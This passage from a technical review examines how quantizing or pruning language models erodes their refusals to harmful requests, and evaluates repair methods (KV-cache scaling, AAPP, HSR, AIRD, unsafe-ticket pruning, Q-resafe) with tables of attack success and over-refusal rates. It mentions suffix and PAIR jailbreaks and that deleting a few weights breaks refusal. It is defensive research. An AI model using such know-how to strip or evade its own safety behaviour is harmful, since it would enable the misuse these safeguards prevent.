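| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 96.9 | 55.8 | 43.7 | 5.5, 27 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 | 93.8 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 6.9, 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 91.8 | 7.7, 2,589 |
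| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 90.3 | 6.5, 44,985 |

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of silent damage because its perplexity rose by only 3% while it lost 15.2% of its refusals. But its overall refusal rate fell by just 1.2 points, because it lost 50 refusals and gained about 44 new ones.

In every AdvBench test where the refusal rate fell by more than 4 points, perplexity rose by at least 25%, so these larger losses were detectable from perplexity. Qwen-2.5-7B hardly produced language at 4 bits, so the labels on its replies mean little, and repairing it restores its general ability as well as its refusals.

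### One large channel

A channel is one position in the key or value vector. A few channels hold much larger numbers than the rest. Like the outlier weight in the first section, they make a shared scale too coarse for the other channels. The resulting rounding errors change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

In this example, a key has four channels stored at 3 bits, where the largest stored integer is 3. If all four channels share one scale, the 12 in the fourth channel makes it 12/3 = 4, and everything below 2 rounds to zero. In the last column, each channel has its own scale. If the largest values the channels reach over many tokens are 0.9, 0.6, 1.2 and 12, the scales are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 4.

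| Channel | Original key | One scale for all | Two groups of two | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 12.00 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Score for the query (2, −1, 1, 0) | 2.15 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.00 |

This query gives no weight to the large channel, so using a single scale for all channels erases its entire score. Giving each group of channels its own scale limits the error to the group containing the outlier. The study uses groups of 64 channels.

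Finer scales help only if the information that matters lies outside the outliers. The study gives a formula for the share of squared error on the safety-relevant channels that per-channel scales remove:

1 − (average of R_c² over those channels) / R²

where R_c is the range of channel c and R is the largest range in the layer. If the first three channels above carry the refusal, the result is 0.99. If only the fourth does, it is zero. The formula concerns numerical error, so it doesn't directly predict how many refusals will survive.

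### Finding the critical layer

The researchers quantized one layer's cache to 3 bits with a single scale and left the other layers at 16 bits. They then ran 63 prompts of their own (19 direct harmful requests, 21 attempts to extract private information and 23 jailbreaks) and counted the lost refusals. They repeated this for every layer. The critical layer is the one whose quantization lost the most refusals.

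In Qwen-2.5-7B, the critical layer was the first, layer 0, which alone caused the model to lose 33 of its 48 refusals. Yi-1.5-9B had no single critical layer, and 33 of its 48 layers each caused it to lose more than 10% of its refusals. But Yi refused only 34 of the 63 prompts to begin with, so losing four refusals was enough to pass 10%. On AdvBench, no Yi layer caused a loss of more than 5.9%. For the other four models the researchers checked, the critical layer was the same on both prompt sets.

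They then quantized the critical layer again with one scale per channel. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of the loss that this removes:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with per-channel scales) / (refusals lost with one scale)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the number of lost refusals fell from 33 to 15, so the PCR is 54.5%. The next table gives the PCR for all eleven models. Its last column shows how much groups of 64 reduced lost refusals in a separate 3-bit test.

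| Model | Lost with one scale (%) | Lost with per-channel scales (%) | PCR (%) | Reduction with groups of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 8.7 | 0.0 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.9 | 3.8 | 92.6 | 68.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.3 | 7.5 | 88.9 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 33.3 | 4.2 | 87.5 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 7.9 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3 | 2.1 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
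| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 5.9 | 70.0 | −45.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.6 | 8.7 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.8 | 31.2 | 54.5 | 15.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.5 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

PCR describes one layer at 3 bits, so Gemma's 100% doesn't mean that per-channel scales repair the whole model. That 100% is also based on a drop from three lost refusals to zero. Mixtral's row comes from AdvBench, and its PCR on the 63 prompts was only 40%.

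Groups of 64 raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's lost refusals from about 47% to 68.6%. The researchers attribute this to refusal being spread over many layers, but in their own scan only three of the model's 32 layers had lost more than 10%. On 200 AdvBench requests, groups of 64 cut lost refusals from 100% to 21.5%, so the increase may be specific to the smaller prompt set.

### From diagnosis to remedy

The study recommends a remedy based on PCR. When PCR is below 30%, the engineer should keep the critical layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, the engineer should combine groups of 64 with one or more 16-bit layers. Above 70%, groups of 64 should be enough, unless many layers are sensitive.

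The evidence doesn't fully support the study's claim that this rule chose correctly for every model. The study derived the thresholds from its own models, none of which had a PCR below 30%. It also didn't test the combinations of remedies that the rule prescribes for the PCRs of Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B. On AdvBench, per-channel scales reduced Qwen's losses at layer 0 from 82.9% to 21.4%, a PCR of 74%. For Qwen, with that PCR and only two sensitive layers, the rule would prescribe groups of 64, which recovered just 2.4% of its losses at 4 bits.

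The study recommends computing PCR from 20 prompts, but that can be too few. When the researchers drew different sets of 20 prompts from AdvBench, Mistral-7B's PCR ranged from 0% to 100%.

PCR did better on a model that was not used to set the thresholds. OLMo-2-7B had a PCR of 100%, and groups of 64 reduced its losses on 200 AdvBench requests from 58% to zero. The effects of rotation before 2-bit quantization also matched the order of the models' PCRs, which is consistent with the theory. Rotation cut Gemma's losses from 91.7% to 0%, helped Mistral-7B and LLaMA less, and raised Qwen-2.5-7B's losses from 80.2% to 92.4%.

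KIVI, an existing cache quantizer that uses per-channel scales for keys and groups of 32 for values, gives more mixed support. At 2 bits it recovered 96.8% of Gemma's losses but only 22.1% of DeepSeek's, despite DeepSeek's PCR of 87.5%. KIVI did not increase the losses in any test, so always guessing that finer scales help would have predicted the direction correctly as often as PCR did.

### What the remedies recovered

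The researchers tested a remedy for each of nine models on AdvBench, at a precision where most of the models had lost many refusals. The last column gives the loss of refusals for an ordinary cache with more bits but no remedy.

| Model and cache bits | Remedy | Lost without remedy (%) | Lost with remedy (%) | Recovered (%) | Lost with more bits, no remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 | Layers 0–1 at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 97.8 | 0.2 (8 bits) |
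| Gemma-2-9B, 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 0.8 (3 bits) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2 | 2.5 | 94.5 | 1.2 (3 bits) |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6 | 7.6 | 85.3 | 3.7 (4 bits) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | Layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 | 84.2 | 4.8 (4 bits) |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 72.6 | 5.4 (4 bits) |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 59.0 | 3.2 (8 bits) |
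| Mistral-7B, 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 52.0 | 2.7 (8 bits) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4 | Groups of 64 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 (8 bits) |

The recovered figure counts only lost refusals, so it isn't quite the same as the recovered share defined earlier. LLaMA had lost four refusals, too few for a meaningful percentage.

The best evidence that the choice of layer matters comes from Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers also tried choosing layers by how much attention they receive, and kept layers 5 and 22 at 16 bits. This used the same amount of memory, but the model still lost 88.9% of its refusals. The studies of protected weights did not include such a comparison.

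Protecting more layers didn't always help. Keeping layer 0 at 16 bits reduced Qwen's loss to 5.4%, layers 0–1 to 1.9% and layers 0–2 to 0.6%, but with layers 0–3 it rose to 5.8%. The researchers suspect a mismatch where high-precision layers feed into low-precision ones. Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for methods such as Lee and colleagues', which add up the expected damage from each layer as if the layers were independent.

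In some cases, a safety instruction at the start of the conversation was a remedy that took fewer resources. It cut Mistral-7B's losses at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. But at 2 bits it raised LLaMA's losses from 58.1% to 74.4%, perhaps because the cache stores the instruction at 2 bits too.

### Harmless requests

The researchers ran the 320 direct requests of HarmBench, another public set, and found broadly the same differences between models. They also ran XSTest and its 200 accompanying unsafe prompts. At 4 bits, ten of the eleven models refused harmless prompts at rates within 2 points of those before. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 97.2%, but it was producing very little sensible text.

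At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B looked safe on AdvBench but over-refused more often. It lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals, and its overall refusal rate on that benchmark rose from 93.1% to 96.3%. On XSTest, it refused 30.4% of the harmless prompts, up from 7.6%.

These XSTest results are for caches without a remedy. The study doesn't report over-refusal rates for repaired caches, so some of the recovery could be over-refusal.

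### Memory and speed

The study lists a 7% memory overhead for keeping two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits, but 7% is those layers' share of the layer count. Each takes four times as much space as a 4-bit layer, so the cache grows by 21%. Damage to the keys caused nearly all of Qwen's losses (92.2% with only the keys at 4 bits, against 0.6% with only the values), so protecting just the keys in those two layers might halve the extra memory.

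The listed overhead for Phi-3.5-mini is 47%, but keeping 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits and the others at 3 makes the cache three times as large as keeping every layer at 3 bits. This mixed cache averages 9.1 bits per number, more than a plain 8-bit cache, with which Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals.

The listed overhead of about 3% for groups of 64 channels assumes that each group's scale and offset are stored in as few bits as the cache entries. With a 16-bit scale, the overhead would be about 8% at 4 bits and 14% at 2 bits. Even then, Gemma's repaired 2-bit cache would be about a quarter smaller than a plain 3-bit one, though it loses 2.7% of refusals, compared with 0.8% for the 3-bit cache.

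Finer scales can slow a program down. Rakka and colleagues point out that per-channel activation scales complicate matrix multiplication, because one scale no longer applies to the whole result. The KV-cache study avoids this problem by converting the entries back to 16 bits before the multiplication. In its vLLM test on Qwen-2.5-7B, groups of 64 and KIVI each added less than 1% to the response time of a plain 4-bit cache. Finding the critical layer and computing PCR took about 35 GPU minutes per model.

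## Keeping or restoring safety in pruned models

Pruning deletes weights, whereas quantization keeps an approximate copy of every weight. In a quantized model, an engineer can protect refusal by making some of the copies more accurate. In a pruned model, an engineer can instead stop the pruning program from deleting the weights that refusal depends on, or repair the model afterwards by restoring some weights or editing those that remain.

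### Choosing channels afresh for each batch

Ordinary pruning deletes weights once, while dynamic pruning skips the channels that contribute little to each batch of prompts. Skipping channels saves computation but not memory, because the next batch may need different channels, so all the weights have to stay loaded. Probe Pruning, one such method, first runs a few tokens from the batch through the next few layers and uses their activations to decide which channels to skip for the whole batch.

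That decision takes no account of refusal. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, add a check for harmful prompts and call the result Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP). They first run three collections of prompts through the model and store each channel's energy, the sum of its squared activations. One collection is general web text from C4. The other two come from WildJailbreak and contain harmful and harmless requests. When a batch arrives, the program takes five steps:

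1. It picks the most important tokens in the batch and builds a small probe from them.
2. It runs the probe a few layers ahead and records each channel's energy.
3. It compares these energies with the stored ones for harmful and harmless prompts.
4. It scores the channels and drops the lowest. If the batch looks harmful, it first reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.
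5. It runs the whole batch through the remaining channels.

For step 3 the program divides the energies by their total, so that they sum to 1, and computes two distances (Kullback–Leibler divergences):

KL_harm = Σ p log(p / q_harm)

KL_safe = Σ p log(p / q_safe)

Here p is the batch's share of energy in each channel, and q_harm and q_safe are the stored shares. Suppose there are three channels, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), q_harm = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and q_safe = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Then KL_harm is 0.04 and KL_safe is 0.27, so the batch looks much more like the harmful prompts. In the paper's formula, the check triggers when KL_harm − KL_safe reaches a set margin. The difference here is −0.23, so the check would not trigger with a positive margin. But according to the paper's description, the check triggers when the batch is closer to the harmful prompts, so the printed formula probably has its two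 terms swapped.

The score in step 4 combines a channel's outgoing weights with its energy, which is first blended with the stored values for general text. With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, the program keeps 700. In the main experiments, when the check is triggered, the program reserves 300 of those places for the channels with the most energy on harmful prompts and fills the other 400 by score. The check adds a little arithmetic, but the rest stays the same.

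Patel and colleagues describe the reserved channels as critical to alignment but choose them only by how active they are on harmful prompts. Some may be just as active on every kind of text. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding weights that also ranked highly for general ability. Reserving the 300 channels most active on harmless prompts would have been a useful control.

### What AAPP preserved

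Patel and colleagues tested the models on WildJailbreak prompts that they had not used to compute the stored energies. They pruned only the inputs to the last matrix of each attention block and neuron block, and skipped the first six and last three layers. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts with AAPP, 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% with channels chosen at random. The 50% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 38% to 57%. On Gemma-3-12B the relative gain over Probe Pruning was 13%.

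The paper also measures how often each pruned model fails to refuse when it should, treating the unpruned model's behavior as perfect. If we count the rate for Probe Pruning as the damage, we can calculate the share recovered directly from these rates.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Missed refusals, Probe Pruning (%) | Missed refusals, AAPP (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.15 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 0.31 |
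| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 31.3 | 25.4 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.15 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.3 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 0.46 |

These shares are modest. The paper's text gives different figures for Llama at 0.3 (35.3% and 21.6%), which would make the share 0.39.

Patel and colleagues also scored the replies with Perspective, a service that rates how abusive a text sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, toxicity peaked at 0.044 with Probe Pruning, at a pruning ratio of 0.2. With AAPP it stayed near 0.0075, about the same as for the unpruned model. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, toxicity reached 0.08 with Probe Pruning and stayed below 0.02 with AAPP.

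At high pruning ratios the toxicity scores fell again. Patel and colleagues warn that this may only be because heavily pruned models write flatter, less coherent sentences that sound less toxic. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar effect at 50% sparsity, where models complied with fewer harmful requests because more of their output was incoherent, not because they refused more. Toxicity is a weak measure of refusal even when the text is fluent, since polite instructions for building a weapon would score low.

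AAPP needs harmful prompts but no answers to them, and it needs no training. It keeps the original weights in memory. For Llama at a ratio of 0.3, accuracy rises from 62.4% to 74.1%. The accuracy figures include harmless prompts, but the paper doesn't report over-refusal separately. The check also applies to a batch as a whole, so in batches of 20, the size used in the experiments, one harmful request among 19 ordinary ones might not trigger it.

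### Putting back a few thousand weights

When someone has already pruned a model, the original weights can still help. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, put a tiny number of them back. They work mainly on vision-language models, whose ASR rose by 2.7 to 15.5 points when Wanda deleted half the weights. Their method, HSR, first finds attention heads that matter for safety and then individual weights inside those heads. (The paper calls these "neurons", but its formulas select single weights.)

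1. The program switches off one attention head of the original model at a time, by multiplying its query, key or value matrix by a number close to zero. It runs harmful requests and measures how far the main directions of the model's activations rotate as a result. It keeps the few heads that cause the largest rotation.
2. It scores every weight in those heads twice, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary requests with helpful answers. The scoring rule can be Wanda's, SparseGPT's or SNIP.
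3. It puts back a deleted weight if the weight ranks high for safety and narrowly missed the cut for general ability.

In the best setting for one model, the method restored deleted weights that ranked in the top 35% for safety and had narrowly missed being kept for general ability, ranking between the 50th and 70th percentiles, counting from the most important. For example, a deleted weight at 60% for general ability and 20% for safety would be restored. One at 90% for general ability would stay deleted however important it was for safety. Li and colleagues set this limit to avoid harming general ability.

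The next table covers all six models after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity. The ASR is the average over two sets of harmful requests with images, 968 in all. Llama Guard judged the replies.

| Model | ASR unpruned (%) | ASR pruned (%) | ASR with HSR (%) | Recovered share | Weights put back per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
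| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 1.04 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 0.37 | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 0.15 | 80 |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 6.5 |

In a model with 7 billion weights and half of them deleted, two per million is about 7,000 weights, which take almost no space to store. But five of the six models recovered only 15% to 37% of the lost safety, and some of the gains are very small. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 gave seven fewer harmful replies out of 968.

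Li and colleagues got full recovery for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral with the best setting from a search they scored on the same test requests. Widening the safety cut from the top 35% to the top 50% gave an ASR of 16.0%, and the recovered share would be 0.54. Using eight heads gave 16.6% and a share of 0.36. They attribute the weaker recovery to weights that harm safety, and support this with a version that restores whole heads. On Qwen2.5-VL, that version restored 650 times as many weights as HSR and scored 9.4% on one test set, compared with 9.0% for HSR, a difference of two replies out of 500. They did not test restoring the same number of randomly selected weights, so the results don't show how much HSR's choice of weights matters.

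### Pruning less, or with another method

The paper's other tests suggest that the way an engineer prunes a model matters more than the repair. On Qwen2.5-VL at the same sparsity:

| Pruning method | ASR pruned (%) | ASR with HSR (%) | General ability, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 14.5 | 11.0 | 88.6 |
| SNIP | 6.4 | 4.2 | 88.7 |
| SparseGPT | 3.1 | 2.7 | 87.3 |

Switching from Wanda to SparseGPT, without any repair, removed 90% of the damage and lowered general ability by 1.3 points. HSR removed 27% of the damage. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, which may explain the difference, but one model is not enough to establish this.

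Pruning slightly less had an effect similar to that of HSR. Qwen2-VL had an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.7% at 40% sparsity without HSR, compared with 16.8% at 50% sparsity with it. At 60%, HSR lowered the ASR only from 27.1% to 25.6% but, oddly, raised the model's average score on general tests from 48.2 to 63.4. Li and colleagues suggest that each weight matters more in the Qwen models because their attention heads share keys and values.

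HSR also slightly lowered the ASR of two pruned text-only models, but by less than the margin of error for the 100 AdvBench requests used. Pruning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ASR from 0% to 6%, and HSR lowered it to 4%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pruning raised it from 4% to 23%, and HSR lowered it to 19%. Accuracy on a yes/no reading test fell by 0.8 and 1.4 points after HSR.

HSR needs no training, but it does need the original weights, harmful requests paired with refusals, and about 128 examples of each kind. Li and colleagues tested general ability but not over-refusal.

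### The refusal direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili repair a pruned model without putting any weights back. Their method builds on the refusal direction, which they compute by running 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recording the activations at a chosen layer and token position:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

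Each combination of layer and token position after the instruction gives one candidate direction. The program tests each candidate on a separate set of prompts by removing it from all the activations and counting how many refusals disappear, then adding it on harmless prompts and counting how many refusals appear. It selects the candidate whose removal eliminates the most refusals, as long as adding it causes refusals and removing it barely changes the answers to harmless prompts.

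Both the pruned and the quantized models still had a single direction that controlled refusal. In the quantized models, which were all 8-bit, this direction came from the same layer and position as in the original model and was nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). Pruning at 50% sparsity usually changed both the location and the direction. The similarity fell to between 0.34 and 0.54 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and to 0.73 and 0.90 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

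Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this shift in the refusal direction explains why pruned models refuse less. However, the low similarities are between directions from different layers or token positions, and directions from two positions in the same unpruned model could differ too. In the one pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90, but the ASR under the suffix attack still rose from 1% to 13%. Kadadekar's quantized copies also weaken this explanation, because many stopped refusing although their refusal directions had hardly moved.

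### Strengthening the original direction

The repair, called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), changes two matrices in one layer, the ones through which the attention block and the neuron block write their results into the model's running activations:

W_new = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

where W is the pruned matrix, r is the refusal direction of the original model, and α is 0.02 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the neuron matrix. If the pruned matrix would have written y, the new one writes y + α · r · (rᵀy). The edit measures how much of y lies along r and adds a little more of the same.

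If r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and y = (1, 2), then rᵀy is 2.2, and with α = 0.02 the matrix outputs (1.03, 2.04). The part along r grows by 2%, from 2.2 to 2.24. If r were ten times as long, the matrix would output (3.64, 5.52), and the part along r would triple to 6.6. The paper uses separate symbols for the full-length direction and its unit-length version, and the formula contains the full-length one, so the strength of the edit depends on the length of r in each model.

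The edit can only amplify what the matrix already writes along the refusal direction r, so it has no effect if pruning has removed that component entirely. If the matrix writes against r on a harmless request, the edit pushes its output further from refusal, which might limit over-refusal.

Chhabra and Khalili report the effect on AdvBench as relative changes in ASR. The AIRD column in the next table gives the pruned model's ASR under the suffix attack after applying those changes. All figures except the shares are percentages.

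| Pruned model | Unpruned | Pruned | After AIRD | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda on Alpaca | 9 | 24 | 14 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 9 | 13 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 9 | 35 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on Alpaca | 1 | 13 | 11 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first row shows the largest gain, which the paper describes as an improvement of up to 41%. Calibrating Wanda on refusals gives almost the same result, 13%, with no edit. Magnitude pruning did the most damage, and AIRD repaired little of it. On plain requests, AIRD lowered the magnitude-pruned model's ASR from 60% to 48%, compared with 16% before pruning. Under the sampling attack without chat markers, the ASR rose slightly, from 49.6% to about 51%.

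Some of the Llama-3 figures can't be right. The paper lists a drop of 18.4% on plain requests for the model calibrated on refusals, but that model had answered only one request out of 100, so any drop would have to be 100%. The 18.4% figure would fit the sampling attack without chat markers, so the columns may have been swapped.

To check that the edit left the models coherent, Chhabra and Khalili repeated their five general tests, and no score changed by more than 2 points. Because these tests are all multiple-choice or yes/no, they would miss a decline in the quality of longer answers. Chhabra and Khalili also didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because in their own experiments, adding the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests.

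The study applied AIRD only to pruned models, although it also examined 8-bit ones. AIRD assumes that compression has moved the refusal direction, which had not happened in the 8-bit models. The formula could also be applied to a 4-bit model, but the edited matrices would have to be rounded again or kept at higher precision. In a pruned model, the edit replaces the zeros in the two matrices with nonzero values. In Llama-2-7B, these matrices hold about 62 million of the 6.7 billion weights, so the file grows by less than 1%.

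Finding the direction r takes about 15 minutes, and AIRD then takes less than ten seconds. The method needs harmful instructions but no answers to them. It needs the original model only to compute r, a list of 4,096 numbers for these models, so a developer could publish r with the weights and let others run the repair without the original.

### When whole layers are gone

AIRD and HSR work only if the layer they edit still exists. For models that have lost whole layers, the usual remedy is retraining. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* trains a LoRA correction on the unpruned model's answers to a mixture of prompts, including harmful ones. One run used a million tokens and took 239 to 371 weight updates. Most of the Llama and Qwen runs fit on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory.

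This recipe requires the original model and harmful requests, but no handwritten refusals. Because the answers come from the original model, its tendency to refuse harmless requests returns too. The study measured this over-refusal on 100 harmless XSTest prompts and also tested 100 unsafe ones. It counted a reply as a refusal if the first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases.

### Deleting weights to make a model safer

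Wei and colleagues broke refusal by deleting fewer than 3% of a model's weights. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) delete about 3% and make models refuse more. They call the deleted weights "unsafe tickets" after the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work. They suppose that some of these subnetworks produce harmful answers and survive safety training. They aim to improve models that answer too many harmful requests, whether or not compression is the cause.

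1. The program asks the model many harmful questions and sorts its replies into safe and unsafe with Llama Guard and a list of refusal phrases. It groups similar replies and keeps 32 varied examples of each kind, cut to 50 tokens.
2. It computes Wanda's score for each weight on the two sets, counting only the tokens of the reply.
3. It divides the unsafe score by the safe score and rescales the results within each matrix. It then adds up the top 10% in each matrix to find the matrix most involved in unsafe replies.
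4. It deletes that top 10%, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has removed 3% of the model's weights.

The paper doesn't mention that the division in step 3 cancels the weight's size, which is a factor in both Wanda scores. Suppose an input is typically 3 on unsafe replies and 1 on safe ones. A weight of 0.4 scores 1.2/0.4 = 3, and a weight of 0.07 scores 0.21/0.07 = 3. All the weights attached to the same input therefore get practically the same score, so the method in effect disconnects whole input channels.

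A slower version uses beam search, which keeps the five best partly pruned models at each round instead of one. It compares them by their losses on safe and unsafe replies. The printed formula favors models with a high loss on safe replies and a low loss on unsafe replies, the opposite of the stated aim, so it probably contains another sign error.

The table shows the results of beam search. A reply counts as unsafe if Llama Guard flags it and it contains no refusal phrase. Over-refusal is the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests that the model refuses. A model judge scores quality out of 10.

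| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after (%) | Over-refusal, before and after (%) | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8, 1.2 | 22.7, 46.0 | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7, 3.8 | 21.0, 41.0 | 8.13, 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2, 4.3 | 17.7, 25.3 | 8.78, 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8, 3.8 | 16.3, 24.3 | 8.90, 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0, 0.7 | 40.2, 43.0 | 7.40, 6.97 |
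| Gemma-7B | 5.7, 1.0 | 42.5, 65.0 | 7.35, 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained | 20.2, 3.7 | 43.0, 24.3 | 8.61, 7.13 |

Unsafe replies fell sharply in every model, and for Mistral-7B the 95% confidence intervals before and after are far apart. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often on that model. The success rate fell from 53.2% to 17.5% for the suffix attack and from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly.

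The drawback is over-refusal, which roughly doubled in both versions of Mistral-7B. Si and colleagues deserve credit for measuring it, as neither HSR nor AIRD was tested for it. Among the alternatives they tried on Mistral-7B, a long safety instruction at the start of each conversation eliminated unsafe replies but raised over-refusal to 59.7%. DPO raised it by only 1 point but left 17.0% of replies unsafe. The exception is the Llama-3 model in the last row of the table, which had lost much of its safety training through further fine-tuning. Pruning lowered its over-refusal as well.

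The definition of an unsafe reply may overstate how much the method improves safety. The list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful reply with a disclaimer that uses either word counts as safe. If pruning makes such disclaimers more common, part of the measured improvement does not reflect fewer harmful replies.

For Mistral-7B, the quick version took under eight minutes and used 18 GB of GPU memory, while beam search took 41 minutes. The largest model needed 48 GB and more than four and a half hours. The method needs no earlier copy of the model, so a user with only the compressed file could run it, provided they have harmful questions and a classifier to judge the replies. The model must also give enough harmful answers for the method to learn from.

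The 8-bit result shows that the method works on a quantized model, but not that it repairs damage from quantization. Even before pruning, the 8-bit Mistral-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe replies than the original. Si and colleagues did not test a 4-bit model.

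## Brief safety training after quantization

Someone with a quantized model can try to restore its refusals with a short training run. The best-known method is Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their main version corrects the quantized weights through preference training and leaves all of them at low precision. Another version skips the training and keeps selected weights at 16 bits.

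### The algorithm

Q-resafe needs the quantized model, the full-precision model and a set of prompts.

1. The program gives each prompt to both models and samples an answer from each. It labels the full-precision model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to judge them.
2. It computes a SNIP score for every weight of the quantized model and marks the top 60% as safety-critical. It repeats the scoring every 1,000 updates, because the ranking can change during training.
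3. It trains a LoRA correction with the DPO loss, and a mask limits the updates to the marked weights. The reference model in the loss is the quantized model as it was before the patch.
4. After each update it rounds the correction to the low-precision format and adds it to the quantized weights.

In symbols, the patched weights are

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

where Q₀ holds the quantized weights, A and B are the two thin LoRA matrices, M is 1 for marked weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Anyone without the full-precision model could take the preferred answers from another well-aligned model, and Chen and colleagues suggest GPT or Claude.

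### One prompt through a full step

If the full-precision model refuses a request for a phishing email and the 4-bit copy writes the email, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the email the rejected one.

The four weights from the first section can form a 2×2 matrix, with 0.12 and −0.40 in the top row and 0.35 and 0.07 in the bottom row. At 4 bits, on a grid with steps of 0.057, they become 0.114, −0.400, 0.343 and 0.057. With the safety gradients invented earlier, their SNIP scores are 0.057, 0.120, 0.069 and 0.046. If the program marks half the weights, it picks −0.400 and 0.343.

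At the first update the patched model and the reference are identical, so the loss is 0.69. The program then adjusts A and B slightly, at a learning rate of 0.000005, to make the refusal more likely and the email less likely. The product AB is still far below half a grid step, so it rounds to zero and the model answers exactly as before. But A and B keep their unrounded values, so the changes add up over many prompts.

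Suppose that after many updates A is (0.2, 0.1) and B is (0.1, 0.3).

| 4-bit weight | Marked? | Entry of AB | Grid steps after rounding | New weight, by the formula | New weight, by the printed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | no | 0.02 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| −0.400 | yes | 0.06 | 1 | −0.343 | −0.343 |
| 0.343 | yes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 0.057 | no | 0.03 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.114 |

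The last row shows a discrepancy between the paper's formula, which masks the product AB, and its printed algorithm, which masks only the updates to A and B and then rounds the whole product. A mask on A and B can't single out scattered weights, because each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. Here the two marked weights occupy both rows and both columns, so the program has to train all of A and B, which also changes the unmarked 0.057. If 60% of the weights in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns are marked, practically every row and column will contain marked weights. Chen and colleagues don't define how they convert the mask on the weights into masks on A and B, so their patch may change many weights that they describe as untouched.

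They also don't say which grid the rounded correction uses. They list the patched 4-bit Llama at 3.5 GB, which is consistent with rounding the correction to the original grid, as in the table. Storing the correction as a separate 4-bit matrix would double the file size.

### A weak brake

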